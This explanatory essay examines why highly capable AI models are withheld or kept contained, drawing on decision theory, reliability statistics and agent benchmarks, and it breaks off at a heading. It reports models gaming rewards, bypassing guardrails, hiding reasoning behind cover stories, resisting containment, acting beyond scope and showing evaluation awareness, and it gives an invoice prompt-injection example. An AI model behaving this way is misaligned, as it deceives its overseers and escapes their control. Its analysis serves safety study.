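# Highly capable AI models that are not trusted to act: the capability overhang and its consequences

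## What the gap is and why it arises

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an AI model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*.

The gap is the difference between what a model can do and what people permit it to do on its own. It can arise when a model is very capable but too unreliable, because its makers may then refuse to let it act. Capability is what a model can do when somebody prompts it well, gives it the right tools and gets its full effort, whether or not anyone lets it act. Reliability is how consistently the model does what people asked, within the limits they set, across repeated and unfamiliar cases.

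By November 2026, people inside the leading companies were arguing about the gap. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources, who said that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models (the most advanced of their generation) for internal use only, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian account of the same debate, notes that neither company had announced a general halt to releases.

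### Why ability runs ahead of trust

Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave according to the goals and limits that people set for it. This is different from making the system more capable, and reinforcement learning, a widely used training method, can make a system more capable but less aligned.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader (a person or a program) scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose the task is to clear a firm's unpaid invoices, and the score is the number cleared by the end of the day. An attempt that skips the check for duplicates clears more invoices and scores higher, so training strengthens the habit of skipping it, even though this makes the model worse at the job. Mills reported that more capable models become better at gaming their rewards in this way, and even bypass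 safety guardrails when that raises the score.

The method does not make this outcome inevitable, since a grader can also score a model on whether it kept within its limits. OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its safety overview lists changes to its grading among the improvements in alignment. The overview also reports that Astra kept to its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is OpenAI's own, and progress does not seem to have been steady. GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deception than its predecessor in internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

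Besides looking at results, researchers can judge a model by its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. A human or automatic monitor reads this text and can intervene when it contains a plan to break a rule. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or produced a misleading "cover story", though this is testimony from unnamed insiders rather than a published measurement. Even if the insiders are mistaken, written reasoning does not necessarily give a complete picture of what happens inside the model, as eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out, so an innocent-looking chain of thought is some evidence of good behaviour but not proof.

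Tests of behaviour cover only the situations that evaluators thought to include. An impressive result does not show that a model is safe either. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used an unreleased research version of the company's model Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproven for more than 150 years. The communities around Lean, a system for checking proofs by computer, and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, said that they had formally verified the argument. Exame points out that this check applies to one piece of mathematics and does not show that the model is safe in other uses. Mathematics is also an unusually easy field in which to use an untrusted model, because a computer can check a proof regardless of who wrote it, whereas a bank transfer is seldom checked as reliably before the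 money moves.

The difficulty is greatest with agents, AI systems that use tools (such as a browser or a payment system) to take a series of actions towards a goal with limited supervision. A person may still reject a wrong answer in a chat, but an agent's wrong action has already happened. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats being an agent as a matter of degree with four components: how complex a goal the system can achieve, how complex an environment it can work in, how well it adapts to the unexpected, and how far it can reliably reach its goals without human intervention. The paper also describes agentic systems as reliable enough for a reasonable user to trust in certain defined circumstances. The models that companies now hold back do not fit this description neatly, because a model may do very well on the first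 three components while nobody can vouch for how it behaves when left alone.

Time horizon, a common measure of progress, can hide this gap. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of eight hours finishes about half of the test tasks that would take a skilled person a working day. That is a remarkable ability, but a firm would dismiss a clerk who failed half of their assignments. The same model's horizon is shorter at a required success rate of 80%, and many employers would want a rate well above that. A count of finished tasks alone also does not show what the model did in the failed attempts, or whether it kept to its permissions in the successful ones.

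### Three meanings of "capability overhang"

A capability overhang is ability that a model has but that is not in use. (A compute overhang is instead computing power that could quickly yield stronger models once a limit on training is removed.) People have used the term "capability overhang" for at least three situations, which differ in why the ability is unused.

Sometimes a capability overhang exists because nobody has yet discovered everything a model can do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the phrase in this sense in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his website, Clark wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what GPT-4 could do, and that users would discover it together over the coming years. He added that the full range of possible misuses and harms was therefore also unknown.

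In other cases the ability is known and on sale, but most customers don't use it. Osborne (2026), writing as head of OpenAI's programme for national governments, uses the term in *How countries can end the capability overhang* to mean the gap between people who make full use of AI tools and everyone else. He says the typical power user uses about seven times as much of the models' advanced "thinking capabilities" as the typical user. He proposes increasing adoption through training, certificates, and the use of AI in schools and public services.

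Finally, a developer may know that a model has an ability and deliberately keep the model from using it. This is withheld capability, the main subject here. Osborne's remedy does not address it, because training cannot help customers use a model that the developer has not released. Before giving them access, the developer would need evidence about the model's behaviour, or safeguards that work even if the model behaves badly.

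Measurements often mix all three. An office worker might use a powerful model only to tidy up e-mails because she has never learned that it can reconcile accounts, because she has no accounts to reconcile, or because her employer has forbidden its use on the ledger. Usage statistics would show the same light use in each case. They also omit unreleased models, where the most capability may be withheld. The categories also overlap. A company that shelves a model withholds both the abilities it has measured and any it has missed. Clark's corollary gives a cautious developer a reason to shelve a model, since undiscovered abilities are hard to guard against.

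### Two reasons for withholding

Developers may hold a model back because they fear users would misuse it, or because they don't trust how the model itself would act, even for users who mean no harm. These two concerns need different remedies.

GPT-6 Astra illustrates the fear of misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, placed the model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Attackers and defenders would both want this ability, so the remedy is to restrict access according to who the user is. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI released the model but kept its most powerful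 cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users it had flagged as potentially high-risk.

According to CNA, GPT-6.1 Astra pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Sorting users would have done little about this, because the behaviour does not depend on a customer's bad intentions. The developer has to change the model through further alignment training and then show that the change worked. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same month, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The ideal is a safety case, which is a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in other safety-critical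 industries. OpenAI grants that it will be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new behaviour.

Solving one problem need not help with the other. A model that follows its user's instructions exactly is as useful to a thief as to an honest person. In a mixed case, which Shavit and colleagues call a vulnerability, an attacker takes over or undermines an agent that is working for somebody else. For example, a fraudster might hide a line in an invoice telling the reader to send all future payments to a new account. The firm is honest and the model may have no fault that shows up in ordinary work, but the fraudster will get the money unless the model disregards the planted instruction or some control outside the model stops the transfer.

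### How much freedom a model can have

Permission to act is usually a matter of degree. The table lists roles from least to most freedom, using the payment of a firm's invoices as the example task for each.

| Role | What the model does with the invoices | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Explains a payment term, or says whether two bills look like duplicates | Everything else |
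| Drafting for approval | Prepares each payment order | Check and release every payment |
| Acting in an isolated setting | Works through copies of the month's invoices in a test system with no link to the bank | Inspect the result and carry over what is right |
| Acting within a set scope | Pays known suppliers up to a fixed sum when the bill matches an order | Set the limits, deal with exceptions, review the records |
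| Acting freely | Decides whom to pay, when and from which account, and takes on new suppliers | Set the goal and look at the outcome |

In roles that range from answering questions to acting in an isolated setting, the model is contained, meaning that people approve or carry out anything that has an effect outside. A contained model can still use its full ability. In an isolated setting it can work for hours, but it cannot put the results into effect itself. The burden falls on the people who check its work. If a clerk must read every payment order, the model can go no faster than the clerk, even if it could draft thousands in the same time. Containment also depends on the isolation holding, and according to Mills's sources, OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest internal models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

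The large step is from isolation to a set scope, where money leaves the account before anyone has checked the transfer. Whether that step is safe depends on how the limit is enforced. If the bank rejects any transfer above €500, the limit holds however the model behaves, but a limit written only in the model's instructions holds only as long as the model follows them. Failure to stay within scope is what kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. Many of the limits that matter in office work, such as "don't contact the supplier before legal has replied", are hard to build into software, so much of the trust has to rest on the model.

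Several parties can move an agent up or down this range. Shavit and colleagues imagine an assistant that is asked to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late to get a refund. The company that developed the model could have made it more reliable. The company that built the assistant could have blocked it from acting without explicit approval, the user could have refused to let it make purchases, and the airline could have required a human's consent. A developer may therefore allow its model to act while a cautious accounts department limits it to drafting.

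Permission also depends on whether the user is inside or outside the company that built the model. External (public) deployment gives outsiders access, while internal deployment is use within the company, whether or not outsiders also have access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, distinguishes both from an earlier research stage, in which the company contains models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). OpenAI describes alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale for external deployment.

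Limiting a model to a company's own employees reduces the fear of misuse, but not doubt about the model itself. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, similarly covers models before they are deployed. At the "High" level of capability, OpenAI may not deploy a model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks; at "Critical", it must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. Even so, Jain spoke of an "extremely high bar" for models that the company ships to users, while saying that development inside the company should be safe as well. The gap can therefore be much wider for the public than for the company's own staff. The public may have no access to a model that the company's engineers let write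 and run code for most of the day.

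## Decision theory: when it makes sense not to let a capable model act

Decision theory compares options by their expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A firm can use it to decide whether to let a capable model pay invoices alone, have a clerk check the model's work first, or not use the model at all.

Suppose that the model handles a batch of invoices correctly with probability p. A correct batch is worth V to the firm, and a failure that nobody catches (such as money sent to a fraudster) costs L. A clerk can review the batch before any money moves, which costs c and catches a share d of the failures. To keep things simple, assume that a caught failure costs nothing beyond the review and that the clerk never rejects correct work. The expected gain per batch is then:

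- without the model: 0
- with the model and a review: pV − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c
- with the model acting alone: pV − (1 − p)L

Review is better than non-use when p is above (c + (1 − d)L) / (V + (1 − d)L). Letting the model act alone is better than review when the failures the clerk would have caught cost less than the clerk does. This happens when (1 − p)dL is below c, or equivalently when p is above 1 − c/(dL). This condition does not depend on the value of success, V, because the firm earns it with or without review.

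With V at €100, L at €5,000, c at €20 and d at 0.9, not using the model is best if its success rate is below about 86.7%. Review is best between about 86.7% and about 99.6%, and letting the model act alone is best above that.

| Success rate | No use | With review | Acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | €0 | −€40 | −€920 |
| 95% | €0 | €50 | −€155 |
| 99% | €0 | €74 | €49 |
| 99.9% | €0 | €79 | €95 |

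A model that gets 95 batches in 100 right is clearly capable, but the firm would still lose €155 per batch by letting it act alone. If L rises a thousandfold, to €5 million, the success rate required for acting alone rises from 99.6% to 99.99956%, so the firm could tolerate only one failure in 225,000 batches instead of one in 225. Even using the model with review would require a success rate of about 99.98%.

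These thresholds also depend on the reviewer. If the clerk catches only half the failures, review is the best choice only between 96.9% and 99.2%, so careless checking makes review less useful for both weak and strong models. If a review costs more than about €88, it is never the best choice, and the firm should switch directly from not using the model to letting it act alone at about 98%.

Not using the model can also have a value above or below zero. If a clerk doing the whole job by hand would earn the firm €40 per batch, the model with review has to earn more than that, which takes a success rate above 93.3%. If the existing arrangement does harm, the model needs a lower success rate to be worth using. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* makes this kind of case for driverless cars, and adds that widespread use would let the cars learn faster and become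 safer sooner.

In practice the firm does not know p. If it cares only about expected value, it can use its average estimate, but a small doubt can lower that average enough to change the decision. Suppose the firm is 95% sure that the model succeeds 99.99% of the time, but thinks there is a 5% chance that the true rate is only 90%. The average is about 99.5%, just under the threshold, so it makes sense to keep the clerk even though the model is probably reliable enough.

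### How errors add up over a long task

The thresholds apply to whole tasks, and an agent may need a hundred steps to finish one. If every step has to succeed, and each does so independently 99% of the time, the agent completes the task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it completes the task about 90% of the time. In the example, that is enough for use with review but far too low for acting alone. To reach 99.6% over the whole task, the agent could fail on only about one step in 22,500. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes would do better.

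*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied the same idea to the length of tasks. Ord used data from METR, a research organisation that had tested AI agents on 170 tasks, including software engineering and cybersecurity, and estimated how long each would take a person. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that if it has not already failed, it is equally likely to fail in each minute of the task, measured in human working time. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks.

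If the hazard rate is constant, the time horizon at a success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, or about a third of it at 80%, a seventh at 90% and a seventieth at 99%. The best model in the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. That is a quarter rather than the predicted third, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. On his formula, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would reach the invoice firm's 99.6% only on tasks of up to about three minutes.

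People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, it would have fallen to about 6% at twelve hours, but it was still above 20%. This may be because people are better at recovering from mistakes, although Ord noted that mixing people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

Ord has since dropped the constant-hazard hypothesis. In his February 2026 blog post *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he concludes that an agent's hazard rate probably falls as it works through a task. Fergus Hamilton had reached a similar result in late January by fitting a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, the shape, that lets the hazard change over time. A shape of 1 means a constant hazard, and a lower shape means a falling one. Hamilton found shapes of 0.6 to 0.9 for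 the leading models and about 0.37 for people, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026).

If the hazard falls during a task, more of the failures come early, so the model completes more long tasks and fewer short ones than it would with a constant hazard. With a shape of 0.7, the model with the eight-hour horizon would complete 32% of sixteen-hour tasks instead of 25%. But it would reach 99.6% only on tasks of about 20 seconds, compared with three minutes under a constant hazard. Both of these task lengths are extrapolated far beyond the 50% and 80% success rates that METR reports, so they are very uncertain at the success rates that matter for acting alone.

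Zhao argues that this kind of curve cannot show whether the hazard falls within a task. Suppose that half of all tasks have a high, constant risk of failure per minute and the other half have a low, constant one. When tasks are long enough, almost all the agent's successes come from the low-risk half. The average success rate then declines more slowly, as it would if the agent became less likely to fail as it worked. Ord's original paper mentions this possibility in a footnote.

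Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations, because differences between tasks make an agent's successes cluster on certain tasks. Using METR's records of such attempts, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older of two data releases, the results for all five frontier models pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer release, this pattern disappeared when Zhao excluded tasks whose human completion times METR had estimated rather than measured. The analysis is a single-author preprint and relies on assumptions that the data cannot verify, including that attempts at the same task are independent. A rising hazard might also mean only that long tasks are harder for agents than human working times suggest.

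The dispute affects when the clerk should check the work. If most failures come early, the clerk should check soon after the work starts, but if mistakes build on each other, a later check will catch more.

### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose the firm tests the model on n separate batches and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f) to the power of n, which equals 5% when f is roughly 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, since a model with a higher rate would fail at least once in n batches more than 95% of the time.

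In the example, the model can be used with review if its failure rate is at most 13.3%, and 21 clean trials are enough to support that. To act alone, it must fail at most 0.44% of the time, which takes about 670 clean trials to support. If L is a thousand times larger, acting alone takes about 670,000. The reviewed work can supply these trials. A firm that processes 30 batches a day would collect 670 in just over three weeks, but 670,000 would take about 61 years. It would need somewhat more trials than this, because the clerk misses one failure in ten, so some trials that appear clean won't be.

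The 95% bound is stricter than expected value requires. A firm that started by treating every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely would expect a failure rate of 1/(n + 2) after n trials without a failure. It would let the model act alone after 223 such trials. A firm with good reasons for confidence at the start would need fewer, and a suspicious one might need many more.

The rarest failures take the longest to rule out, and they are often the worst. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND, calculates how long this would take for driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.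 Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same fleet could show this for injuries by driving 3.9 million miles without one, which would take two months.

Those figures assume that no deaths occur. If deaths occur and the cars are really 20% safer than human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take roughly 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates of this kind because they use a Gaussian (bell-curve) approximation, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The 275 million mile figure comes from a formula that doesn't use this approximation. The 11 billion mile figure does, but driving that far would involve about a hundred deaths, well above the 30 that Kalra and Paddock set as the minimum for using the approximation. The criticism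 therefore doesn't seem to affect either figure much.

Lorenzo Strigini, who works on the same problem, raised a different objection in a 2025 mailing-list discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He wrote that nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions, so the useful question is how much the test miles add to the confidence people already have. He agreed that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a safe record depends heavily on confidence before it. That dependence is a problem for AI models, because developers have little to base their initial confidence on besides the models' written reasoning, which gives an incomplete picture of what happens inside them.

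The numbers are even larger for software that controls aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this standard would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years. Repairing each fault as it appears is also too slow. In one program the paper analyses, engineers would have had to remove 23 faults to reach the standard, and finding the last would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming are "relatively modest".

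Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. Paying invoices is closer to this case than flying an aircraft, since a firm can run thousands of old invoices through a model overnight. But somebody still has to decide whether each result was right, and Butler and Finelli warned that this often takes much longer than running the test. If the clerk charges €20 to check each batch, 670 trials cost €13,400 and 670,000 cost €13.4 million. Work such as negotiating with a supplier may have no old cases with known right answers.

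### When a clean record misleads

The 3/n bound holds only if the trials are independent of each other and resemble the work that the model will do later.

A model that can recognise tests, an ability called evaluation awareness, may behave well only when it thinks someone is grading it. Whether it passed 670 trials or 670,000, the firm would learn only how it behaves during tests. The firm would need tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary work, or some other kind of evidence. Reviewing real work would help somewhat, but a model might also behave differently when it expects a review.

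New conditions can cause the same problem even if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose that 1% of next year's invoices arrive in a format that the trials didn't include, and the model gets half of these wrong. Even if it handles every other invoice correctly, its failure rate will be 0.5%, above the 0.44% that the firm can accept. Retraining also makes the old record weaker evidence, because the firm collected it on a different version of the model.

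Running many identical copies creates a further problem, since their failures may not be independent. Engineers have long hoped to build a reliable system from several imperfect programs that vote on each answer. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a million, at least two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli pointed out that testing cannot justify the assumption of independence. For example, if each program fails once in 10,000 hours and joint failures happen once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will most likely show no joint failures. The engineers will then believe that the system is hundreds of times more reliable than it is.

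Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program, written by separate programmers, on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Copies of an AI model have even more in common, because they all run on the same trained network and share its weaknesses. The experiment did not involve AI, and copies of a model can still behave differently because they see different documents and their output is usually somewhat random. But when the same unusual input reaches all of them, there is little reason to expect their errors to be independent.

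Suppose a thousand copies each process one batch a day and fail 0.1% of the time. If they fail independently, the firm has about one bad batch a day. If they all fail together, it has none for years and then a thousand in one day. The average loss is the same, so correlation doesn't affect the thresholds if losses simply add up. But it matters a great deal if the firm can absorb a loss of €5,000 a day but would go bankrupt if it lost €5 million at once.

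Correlation also weakens the tests. If a certain line in an invoice makes every copy misdirect the payment, and no test invoice contains that line, a thousand clean trials reveal nothing about this fault. A second copy of the model used as the reviewer is also likely to miss the mistakes it would have made itself, so d is lowest for the failures the firm most needs to catch.

### Why a more capable model may need to be more reliable

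Greater capability usually raises p, which is a reason to give a model more freedom. It can also raise L, because people give stronger models larger tasks and wider access, and such models can do more damage when they go wrong. An agent that can only draft e-mails might embarrass the firm using it, whereas one with GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities might break into a supplier's computers to settle an invoice.

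Suppose a better model takes on work that is ten times as valuable and ten times as costly to get wrong, so that V is €1,000 and L is €50,000, while a review still costs €20. Using the model with review now beats not using it once the success rate exceeds 83.7%, a slightly lower threshold than before. But the threshold for letting it act alone rises from 99.6% to 99.96%. The higher stakes therefore widen the range of success rates in which a contained role is best.

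If the cost of review also rises tenfold, to €200, the thresholds return to exactly where they were. If it rises even faster, because the clerk can no longer follow what the model has done and must call in specialists, review may stop being worthwhile, leaving the firm to choose between trusting the model and not using it. More capable models may also make mistakes that are harder to spot, which lowers d. Greater reliability therefore justifies more freedom only if failures become rarer faster than they become more costly, after allowing for changes in the effectiveness and cost of review.

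### Why people are trusted with less proof

Employers let new clerks make payments without first requiring 670 clean trials, and young drivers get a licence after a short test. Requiring much more of a model may seem a double standard, especially if the model makes fewer mistakes than the clerk.

One reply is that people are liable for what they do. A clerk who steals can lose their job and go to prison, which gives them a reason not to. A model has no money or career to lose, but the companies that build and use it have money to lose. Kalra and Paddock suggested pilot studies of driverless cars in which developers, insurers, the government and consumers share liability. Sharing liability this way could lower L for the firm and make it willing to let the model act sooner. It would reduce the harm itself only by giving the developer a reason to be more careful, so a risk that is acceptable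 to an insured firm may still be unacceptable to everyone else.

People also have a collective track record. The figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles rests on almost 3 trillion miles of driving a year, so an insurer knows roughly what to expect from a new driver with almost no record of their own. There is much less evidence about a new kind of model. Experience with earlier models helps only to the extent that the new one resembles them, and it may not. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, showed more deception than its predecessor in OpenAI's internal tests.

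Third, people's errors are more independent than models' errors. Clerks who learned from the same faulty manual may make the same mistake, but their habits and backgrounds differ, so one will often notice what another has missed. A bad model can also affect far more work than a bad clerk, because thousands of firms may be using it.

These replies are weaker when little is at stake. A firm that trusts a new clerk after a week has no good reason to demand far more proof from a model if a mistake costs €50 and is easy to reverse. When a mistake could be ruinous, employers don't fully trust people either. Many firms require a second signature on large payments, however long the first signatory has worked there.

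## Controlled tests: how far reliability falls short of capability

A firm deciding whether to let a model pay invoices needs to know how often the model fails. It also helps to know whether the failures are random, how much harm they do, and whether the model can tell when it is likely to fail. Most benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, give only an average success rate, often from one attempt at each task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure the rest. The researchers, at Princeton University, borrowed ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided reliability into four dimensions, with twelve metrics between them:

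- **Consistency:** whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** whether it copes with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, and how much harm it does when it breaks them.

They left out attacks by outsiders and the question of whether an agent's goals match its user's. They acknowledge that an agent could do well on their metrics while pursuing the wrong goals.

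### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

The Princeton team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves browsing the web and handling files. They also attempted 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, which simulates a help desk where agents issue refunds and change bookings. The other 24 tasks contain errors. Each agent tried every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the data formats, and made the tools fail with a probability of 20%. Each agent rated its own confidence after finishing, and another model, GPT-4o, searched the records for broken rules.

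Accuracy climbed steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* show a similar difference between weak and strong agents. These are the averages for the five least accurate and the five most accurate of the 15, with everything except accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Five least accurate | Five most accurate |
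|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Predictability | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. Predictability accounts for about 70% of the difference in reliability between the two groups.

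The contrast with accuracy comes partly from how the scores work. Robustness was already near its maximum, so it had little room to improve. It is also fairer to compare how far each group falls short of the maximum. The more accurate group's shortfall is about two-thirds smaller than the other group's in accuracy and about 44% smaller in reliability, so the contrast is weaker than the raw scores suggest. Consistency lags most, with a shortfall only about 20% smaller.

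An agent can also be consistent because it keeps failing. The researchers score the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that succeeds in all five attempts or fails in all five scores 1, while one that succeeds in four scores 0.36. The least accurate agent solved only 16.7% of tasks but scored 0.80 for consistent outcomes, above three agents that solved more than 60%. The invoice firm would still prefer any of those three, so agents can be failing less often than they used to even if their consistency score stays flat.

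Predictability has more direct value to the firm because it could reduce the clerk's work. A model that gets 95% of batches right earns the firm €50 per batch if the clerk reviews everything. If the model flagged 10% of batches as doubtful and all its failures were among them, the clerk could review only those, and the firm would earn €68 per batch. If the flags were no better than random, reviewing only the flagged batches would lose the firm about €135 per batch. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than random at separating successes from failures. Newer models are better at estimating their average success rate, but on GAIA they are not noticeably better at picking out the tasks they will fail.

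Two other results are relevant to office work. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did much worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, but the most common violation across all models was getting an amount of money wrong, such as refunding too much.

### Criticism and later use of the Princeton metrics

The researchers corrected two problems in their study. The formula in their preprint gave a consistency score of zero to any task on which the five attempts disagreed, so a task with one failure scored the same as a task with two. Agents could also access the GAIA answers, sometimes by visiting a website that hosted them, and the researchers blocked the routes they found. They say the main trend held after these corrections and the addition of newer models.

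A reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, objected that equal weights make little sense when a compliance failure costs a bank far more than an unpredictable computing bill. The reviewer also doubted that agents' self-reported confidence, or another AI model's judgement of harm, could be relied on much. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts the metrics but keeps them separate, and recommends setting a minimum for each before testing starts. This seems a better way to decide whether to let an agent act, since a high robustness score can't make up for wrong payments.

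*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applies the same framework to CORE-Bench, in which agents try to reproduce the results of published research, and reports that, by contrast, the most accurate agent was also the most consistent. Agents passed 93% of runs but gave an average confidence of only 32.1%. A firm that used that confidence to decide what a clerk should check would send the clerk a lot of work that was already correct.

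In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan of the Princeton team list reasons their conclusion could be wrong. They concede that their choice of metrics is partly subjective and that reliability might stop mattering if accuracy rose high enough, which they think would mean 99.9% to 99.999% for high-stakes autonomous work. They add that reliability could still be improving quickly, even if more slowly than accuracy, and that on a straight-line projection agents would be fully reliable in three years. They don't believe this projection, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

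### Counting only the tasks that succeed every time

Benchmarks can measure reliability by counting a task as solved only if an agent succeeds in all k attempts. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses this measure, called pass^k, which comes from τ-bench. The more lenient pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of their attempts. The first has a 90% chance on each task, so it will succeed five times out of five on only 59% of tasks (its pass^5 score). The second always solves the same nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, so its pass^5 score is 90%. The second agent is much easier to use, because a firm can learn which tasks not to give it.

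Agents in practice fall between these extremes. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports five runs of a Claude Sonnet model on each of 87 tasks. The model passed 19.3% of all attempts. It passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 (13.8% of the 87) all five times. If its chance had been 19.3% on every task, it would almost never have passed the same task five times, so its successes were concentrated on certain tasks. But a benchmark that ran each task once could have credited it with some tasks that it passes only some of the time. Models differ considerably in how consistent they are. On a set of 50 tasks, results changed between runs on 18% of tasks for GPT-Sol and 46% for Sonnet.

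METR found a similar mixture in GPT-5. Among tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. On these tasks, pass@k would be about twice as high as pass^k.

Even pass^5, which requires an agent to pass the same task five times in a row, is a weak standard for letting a model act alone. An agent that fails a task 45% of the time still has a one-in-twenty chance of meeting it. The invoice firm needed about 670 clean trials.

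### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons let readers compare what a model can do about half the time with what it can do more dependably. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve of its chance of success against task length, and finds the task lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%.

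Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The corresponding figures for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 and 15 minutes. The 50% horizon thus grew almost fivefold between the two models, while the 80% horizon less than doubled.

This pair of models may exaggerate the difference. The margin of error for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was wide, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours. METR says that the two horizons have followed very similar trends across models. METR (2026) later re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error. If the two horizons grow at the same rate, their ratio stays the same, but the gap between them in hours widens.

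METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11 hours or over 270

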